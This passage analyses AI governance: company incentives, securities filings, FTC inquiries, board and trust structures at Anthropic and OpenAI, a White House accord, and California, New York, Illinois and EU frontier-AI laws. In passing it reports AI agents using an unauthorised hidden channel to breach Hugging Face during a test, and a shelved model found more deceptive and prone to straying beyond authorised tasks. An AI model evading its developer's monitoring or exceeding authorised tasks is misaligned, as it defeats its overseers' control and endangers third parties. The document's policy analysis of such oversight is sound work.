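Commercial incentives may also affect which dangers a company researches. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and with problems such as misinformation, persuasion and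 false answers.

Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with these subjects, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies wrote 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53, a wide gap even allowing for the universities' total output, which was more than twice as large. The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. The sample contained no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

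Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicize harms from products they sell. In their figures, companies wrote about accuracy, including false answers and coding errors, at roughly twice the universities' rate. This fits the argument, because customers notice such errors and complain about them. Here a commercial incentive may have produced more safety research.

The study is weak evidence of motive, however. The gap between 4 and 6 per cent is small, and universities neglected the same subjects even though they had no chatbot to sell. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, at 16 per cent against 12 per cent for universities. Strauss and colleagues name a second cause, which is that many AI researchers believe the greatest danger comes from the models' own autonomy. Researchers with that belief would study models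 before release even without a financial incentive. The Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, suggests that studying models before release is not a distraction.

The sample also contains only published papers. The count would be the same whether a company studied persuasion in private or its lawyers blocked a paper. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need a list of the projects researchers proposed, the reasons managers gave for rejecting any of them, and a record of who approved publication.

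### Securities filings

Securities law already requires companies to disclose some facts about their incentives, depending on whether those facts are material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

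If Anthropic's prospectus contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Readers of a misleading system card have no equally simple legal claim.

The threat of such lawsuits may make companies more candid. Anthropic's August risk report omitted the company's doubts about whether it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 2 November, when Anthropic amended the prospectus to add its third-quarter accounts, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it announced that it had. The threat of lawsuits may have had little to do with the disclosure, since METR was finishing its critical review at the time and Anthropic may also have had new evidence. But investors got the warning without having to wait for the next risk report.

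The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the US, doesn't certify that a prospectus is true. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus says that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of it. SEC staff can send questions and ask for changes, and they normally publish this correspondence some weeks after they finish their review. Outsiders may then learn whether the staff pressed Anthropic about safety.

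A long list of risks isn't a reliable guide to what managers believe, either. Nolan counts about 94 pages of them, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the same document, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. Both descriptions can be right, because a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue for hiding it, so its lawyers have reason to mention every risk without emphasizing any.

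Materiality has a more basic limit, because it concerns harm to investors. If an AI agent did $50 million of damage to a bystander and the developer paid nothing, that might not be material for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. At Google or Meta, where AI research is one part of a huge business, an even larger accident could be immaterial.

In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) want the SEC to define material AI incidents, such as systemic failures of a model or important changes to its safeguards. Companies would have to report these promptly, as they have had to report material cyberattacks since 2023. Their annual reports would cover how they govern AI and how far they depend on suppliers of chips, models and cloud computing. Strauss and O'Reilly also want to close the exemptions that let private companies raise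 huge sums without publishing their accounts, as Anthropic could until 2026.

Their proposal would reveal more about commercial pressure than current rules do. It would help less with catastrophic risks, because they think company filings should include only commercial risks, not stories of runaway superintelligence. Anthropic still included existential risk in its prospectus a year later. Even with better definitions, a filing contains the company's conclusions rather than its emails or minutes. Companies can also redact contract terms that they keep private and consider immaterial, which may include some of the terms most useful for studying incentives.

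### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask for facts that no investor would receive. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct and management, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law.

In January 2024, the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Some partners also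 received sensitive technical and business information.

FTC staff were mainly worried about competition. They warned that the deals could make it costly for a developer to change suppliers and could leave other companies short of computing power, but they did not establish that this had happened. The report is useful for safety oversight because it confirms that contracts gave investors some of their influence, though it doesn't show whether any investor used that influence to hurry a release.

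The FTC saw more than it published, because the law forbids it to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The industry also changes a lot in a year. But the FTC could use the same method to examine other incentives. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from people's engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. It could also ask every frontier developer to report who approved its last five releases, which tests it shortened, and whether anyone's bonus depended on the release date.

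When the FTC investigates suspected lawbreaking, it can go further and demand existing documents and sworn testimony. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

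Documents and testimony are much better evidence of motive than a company's written answers. An executive who denies feeling rushed may have to explain an email that asks staff to skip a test. But a company can challenge an FTC demand for such evidence, and the FTC must go to court if the company refuses to comply. The investigation must also concern unfair or deceptive conduct. A reckless internal test might qualify if the company had promised customers that it took more care, but the agency has no general mandate to supervise AI research. If the FTC closes or settles the case, the public may never see the evidence.

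### Pay rules in banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators suspected that banks had rewarded people for taking risks whose losses came after the bonuses were paid. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann showed how this could happen in *The Wages of Failure* (2010). The top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed, had received a total of about $2.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000.

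British rules require large banks to hold back part of their senior managers' bonuses for several years. After misconduct or a serious failure of risk management, the bank can cancel the unpaid part, and it must be able to reclaim money already paid for at least seven years after the award. Supervisors can inspect the pay policies and require changes, while the public mostly sees totals. Regulators shortened the waiting periods in 2025, after complaints that the long waits made it harder for British banks to recruit.

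Some evidence suggests that such rules help. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021) that British banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial crisis after the first version of the rules. The banks were also recovering from a crisis and adjusting to many other new rules at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the change the pay rules caused.

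Giving executives more shares doesn't seem to be a substitute. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. Some of these banks did worse, and their chief executives lost a lot of their own money, so they had probably misjudged the risk. Shareholders also don't bear the whole cost when a bank fails, which is the problem s represents in the release model.

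The US rule that now applies to Anthropic is much narrower. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must reclaim part of an executive's bonus if it was based on accounts that turn out to be wrong, for example because they inflated revenue. The rule doesn't cover a bonus based on a launch that skipped its safety tests. Listed companies must also publish what their top executives earn.

A legislature could extend the British approach to AI developers by requiring them to hold back some of the shares of whoever approves a release. If executives lost these shares whenever the company reported an accident, they would have a new reason not to report one. It would be safer to cancel the shares when somebody hides an accident or skips a required test, provided that an outsider can check whether this happened.

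## Can boards, trusts and internal controls restrain a developer?

A company's board of directors would normally have to apply a pay rule like that one. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed this arrangement so that ordinary investors do not choose most of the directors.

### Directors' duties and public benefit corporations

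Both are Delaware companies. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding (the duty of care) and to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests (the duty of loyalty). Judges rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

Directors can also be held liable for failing to keep themselves informed. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said that they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important problems to their attention. The state's supreme court applied this rule in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. It let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because the board seemed to have had no regular way of hearing about food safety.

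An AI developer's board that never asked how the company contained its models might face a similar claim. A claim over the July breach would be harder to win because OpenAI did have a safety committee and an alert system, even though warnings were passed on poorly. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to OpenAI, not Hugging Face.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial business. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

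The directors decide how to strike this balance. Delaware law protects their decision if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board could therefore delay a profitable model for two months on safety grounds, or release it early, with little fear of a lawsuit. The public benefit form probably matters most when a company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary company who decide to sell must usually seek the best price, while those of a public benefit corporation can accept a lower bid from a buyer who would be more careful with the models.

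Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Press reports valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Two per cent of that would be $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares at the offer price, so listing made a lawsuit much easier to bring. Someone harmed by a model still can't sue on this ground unless they own shares.

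### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial stake power over the board. The trust owns one special share, which carries no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described how the trust would elect gradually more directors. The trust now elects four of the seven.

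The trust has five seats for trustees. Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, but this does not give the committee a veto. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

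Four of the seats were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may therefore depend on others to tell them when a technical decision is dangerous.

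Even if somebody told the trustees that a planned release was too risky, they could not order Anthropic to stop, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could advise the company, try to persuade the four directors they had chosen, and replace any who refused to act. Those four could then outvote the other three directors and tell the chief executive to delay the release, or dismiss him.

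The decision on a release might not reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on a release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The trust also has to keep its board seats filled. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trust had not named a successor. That left it with three of six directors, so it lacked the board majority that was supposed to be its main power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the charter of the time.

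### Changing the trust, and the share offering

Under the same charter, shareholders needed the trust's consent and a large majority of several classes of shares to convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one. But the trust also has a founding agreement, which was not public in October, and loops presumed that this agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

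The November share offering gave the seven founders one jointly held special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, which lets them decide who fills the three board seats outside the trust's control. Investors with preferred shares had previously elected one of those directors. Employees also received shares that let them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

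Public shareholders have almost no influence. According to the prospectus, they generally can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, but also from those who want more caution.

The founders have a financial interest too. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens that interest but would still leave each with billions. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their special share follows the public's votes. That share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

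### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to reorganize in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop it. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted written conditions.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation now controls the commercial business. Stokel-Walker explains that the foundation owns 26 per cent of the shares but appoints, and can remove, every director. Under the conditions, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which lets directors weigh profit in any decision.

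The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees have no power this direct. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote.

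OpenAI also promised to give the states advance notice of significant changes to its governance. An attorney general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose without owning any shares, so at OpenAI a public official can enforce a duty that would otherwise depend on insiders. Anthropic was never a charity, and no state had the same opportunity to demand such promises.

OpenAI's structure also has weaknesses. Many people sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Management also makes the everyday decisions. An internal group assesses each model's risks, then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it. The committee has to notice a bad decision and step in.

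The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so halting a release would not have prevented it. The committee could presumably have insisted on monitors for internal tests, but only if somebody had told it the monitors were missing.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had even clearer formal power. The charity's directors controlled the whole company, and neither its staff nor investors such as Microsoft could vote them out. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

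OpenAI's directors gave few details about why they had dismissed Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

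OpenAI's directors had the legal right to replace the chief executive, but they couldn't make anybody work for the new one. Most of a developer's value lies in its staff, its models and its access to computers. Microsoft already supplied the computers and had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept control of a company with almost no employees.

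The episode is weaker evidence about safety disputes than people sometimes suggest. A law firm's review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, led to the dismissal. Employees might be more willing to support a board that published evidence of a dangerous model. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little, and a better-prepared board might have kept the support of some staff.

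Still, the financial stakes have grown since then. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 16 times the 2023 figure (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An employee who still holds shares has much more to lose if the board stops work.

Anthropic's founders can now ignore an investor revolt at a shareholders' meeting. The trust is less protected against a staff revolt. If the trustees tried to remove Dario Amodei, many employees would probably stay loyal to him and the other founders, as OpenAI's did to Altman, and the founders might also have enough votes on their side to overrule the trust.

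### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House commitments of 29 September 2026 were a short agreement between President Trump and the leaders of six companies on internal oversight. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The accord asks for four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

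- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

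These checks could have helped before the July breach. OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it on the tests that went wrong, which is the kind of gap the internal team should find. The board committee could then have asked why nobody had closed it. Anthropic already has a similar committee for safety and risk. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had chosen both for the board.

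But the layers are not fully separate. The internal team works for the same managers as the people it checks, and the board committee relies on what others report to it. The company will also choose its own external auditor. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so even directors with no other tie to him need his support to keep their seats.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

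| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

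The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the standards for the controls are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last promise is only to "aim" for a meeting. A company that misses any of these dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

### The argument over self-policing

Trump said AI companies should police themselves and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he already saw. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation don't conflict, because companies earn trust through safety.

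The practical argument behind these statements is reasonable. Developers know their own systems better than any government agency does, and can change a control within days of finding a fault. A law might take years to pass and then require tests that no longer measure anything useful. Under the accord, six competitors accepted the same basic structure at once, so a company that hires an auditor need not worry that it alone is paying for one. Congress could later turn whatever works into law, a possibility the accord mentions.

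Critics reply that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had argued in September that industry self-regulation was not enough. Self-policing had already failed at OpenAI, one of the companies that promised to do more of it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times published its report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the breach.

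AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17 per cent. Some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores could understate what they did.

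After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow safety and environmental codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used data that included the Toxics Release Inventory and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. They suggest that some poor performers joined to benefit from its reputation, since it did little to punish members that broke the codes.

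The accord's six signatories are easier to watch than a whole industry, and public attention may partly substitute for a penalty. Journalists will notice if a signatory has no auditor in January, but they would find it much harder to notice that an auditor saw very little.

Some of the companies don't treat the accord as sufficient either. Amodei called it only "a start", and OpenAI had proposed a federal framework for frontier AI in June.

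### Two developers hold back

Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrained themselves in costly ways in autumn 2026, though no law required it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

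This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a release, since OpenAI gave up a major product during a close race. But OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and a state investigation over the July breach, so another accident would have been unusually damaging. It might be less careful after a year without such incidents. It also went without the product for a fairly short time, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

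Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which happens long before a release. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI. The wait is experimental, but it limits internal deployment, which most safety promises barely cover.

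The six-week delay may have little effect on the field as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect could be this small because Anthropic's researchers would keep working on other things and its rivals would keep training models. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it doesn't count what Anthropic might achieve during the delay, such as better security, which could be worth more than the few days gained.

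Anthropic announced the delay ten days after closing its share offering, when it had plenty of cash and its new shareholders had no power to object. The founders had told those shareholders in a letter that, for the sake of safety, the company might move more slowly than it could, even if that put it at a competitive disadvantage. The voting structure therefore seems to have served one of its purposes, which was to let management slow down without asking investors.

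It is less clear whether a board or trust could make an unwilling management slow down. The public explanations came from Jain at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic, who both work in management. A clearer test would be a case where the chief executive wanted to go ahead, OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees refused, and the staff stayed.

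## What do existing laws require of developers beyond publishing documents?

No law made OpenAI shelve a model or Anthropic delay one, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do require frontier developers to do more than publish documents. Depending on the law, a developer must also follow its published safety plan, report accidents, submit to an audit, answer officials' questions or let them test its models. Congress has not passed an equivalent law, but if it did, that law could override the state ones.

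### The four laws

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois followed with laws based on the same definitions: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have the heaviest duties.

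The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of its revenue or where it has its headquarters.

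| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents and internal-use risks | As in California, plus register and name major owners | As in New York, plus an annual audit | Test models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents |
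| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
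| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them. Incident reporting requirements also apply to frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but each state's main penalty clause covers only large developers.

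The state fines are tiny for large developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Lawmakers had considered larger fines. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 shows that the maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the earlier example of a company that gains $300 million by skipping tests, a $1 million fine would not deter the company even if the regulator were certain to notice. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit by a state would also bring bad publicity.

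*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) sets out the maximum European fine, which is large enough to matter. But the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the growth of a fast-growing company. Anthropic earned roughly $4.5 billion in 2025, which would cap a fine in 2026 at about $135 million. The cap for a fine in 2027 would be more than $1 billion.

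### How a voluntary framework becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine without proving that anyone was hurt.

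The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, several of which concern the company as much as its models. It must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July.

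The company chooses what to promise on each subject. For example, if OpenAI put its new rule on pausing after severe alerts in its framework, California could fine it when staff ignored a relevant alert. Ignoring the rule probably doesn't violate SB 53 if the rule stays in internal guidance.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise OpenAI to leave the rule out, or to write that staff will "consider" a pause. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply more easily with vague promises than with precise ones. A company can also amend an inconvenient promise. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to get state approval or wait before acting on the change.

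It is hard to tell whether companies have promised less as a result. Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds by August 2026, after SB 53 took effect, but it also had a good reason to revise its framework, because some of its tests had become too easy to be useful. Companies also have reasons to keep their promises strong, since business customers and journalists read them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

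New York's wording is slightly stricter, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nonetheless treats the two framework requirements as identical. A court or the new state office may have to decide whether the extra words have any legal effect.

The EU's AI Act leaves companies less room to make weak promises because the Act itself requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can therefore object that a company's measures are inadequate even if the company followed its own plan. The drawback is that officials then have to judge what is adequate, in a field where experts often disagree.

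### Reporting incidents

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but set a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened.

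The definition of an incident matters more than the difference between these deadlines. With one exception, an incident requires that a stolen model or a loss of control caused death or injury, or that a "catastrophic risk" caused harm. The three states define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single event. The exception, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

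The July breach fits this definition poorly. It killed nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. OpenAI might have had to report it under the deception category, because its agents used an unauthorised channel during a test of their hacking skills, not a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI. But a lawyer could argue that using a hidden channel is not necessarily deception, or that the breach did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI did file a report, the public may not find out, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

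If the law had defined incidents broadly enough to require reports of near misses within 15 days, the state would have learned of the warning signs of late May by about the middle of June, roughly a month before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. While drafting SB 53, California's legislature instead narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes most of the accidents that could serve as warnings.

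The EU has broader rules for companies that signed its code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

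The EU learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to criticism by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until August.

### Internal use and audits

Large developers must also send the three states a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. This is unusual because most AI rules start to apply when a company releases a product. An early version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but under the final version developers send only summaries, and only to the state.

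California's Office of Emergency Services can do little with the summaries. SB 53 does not authorise it to demand the full assessment or question the staff who wrote it, and the developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" for sending the summaries. In New York, a developer needs a new office's agreement to use a different schedule. That office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, so its staff should have colleagues who know how to scrutinise what companies report about themselves. The office can also write rules that require further reporting, including on what happened after an incident.

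Only Illinois requires an independent audit. California's lawmakers considered one but left it out of the final law, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, including the rule that it follow its own framework. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

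The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do so. An auditor might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before July. Whether the gap counted as a violation would depend on what OpenAI promised in its framework. The audit could therefore expose a weak control without the company having to fix it, although the auditor must recommend improvements when the company has departed materially from the rules.

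The developer may redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and both the public and the state receive the redacted version. It seems odd to withhold trade secrets from the attorney general, who has to enforce the law, when the statute already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests.

### The European AI Office's powers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate a provider in three main ways, under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act:

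- It can request documents and other information that it needs to check compliance. The request must explain its purpose and set a deadline.
- If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider may have to give access to the model through its normal interface or by other means, including source code.
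- It can ask the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. Where necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

The EU can fine a company for refusing a request for information, giving false or incomplete answers, or refusing access to a model, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Any one of these is enough for a fine, so a company can't safely ignore the early steps and wait for a final decision.

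The US state laws contain nothing comparable to this sequence. A state attorney general can investigate a suspected violation and go to court, but the AI Office can start by questioning a developer and go on to examine its model. The three articles still focus on documents and models. They do not let officials search a developer's offices or interview its staff, which Commission inspectors can do in competition cases.

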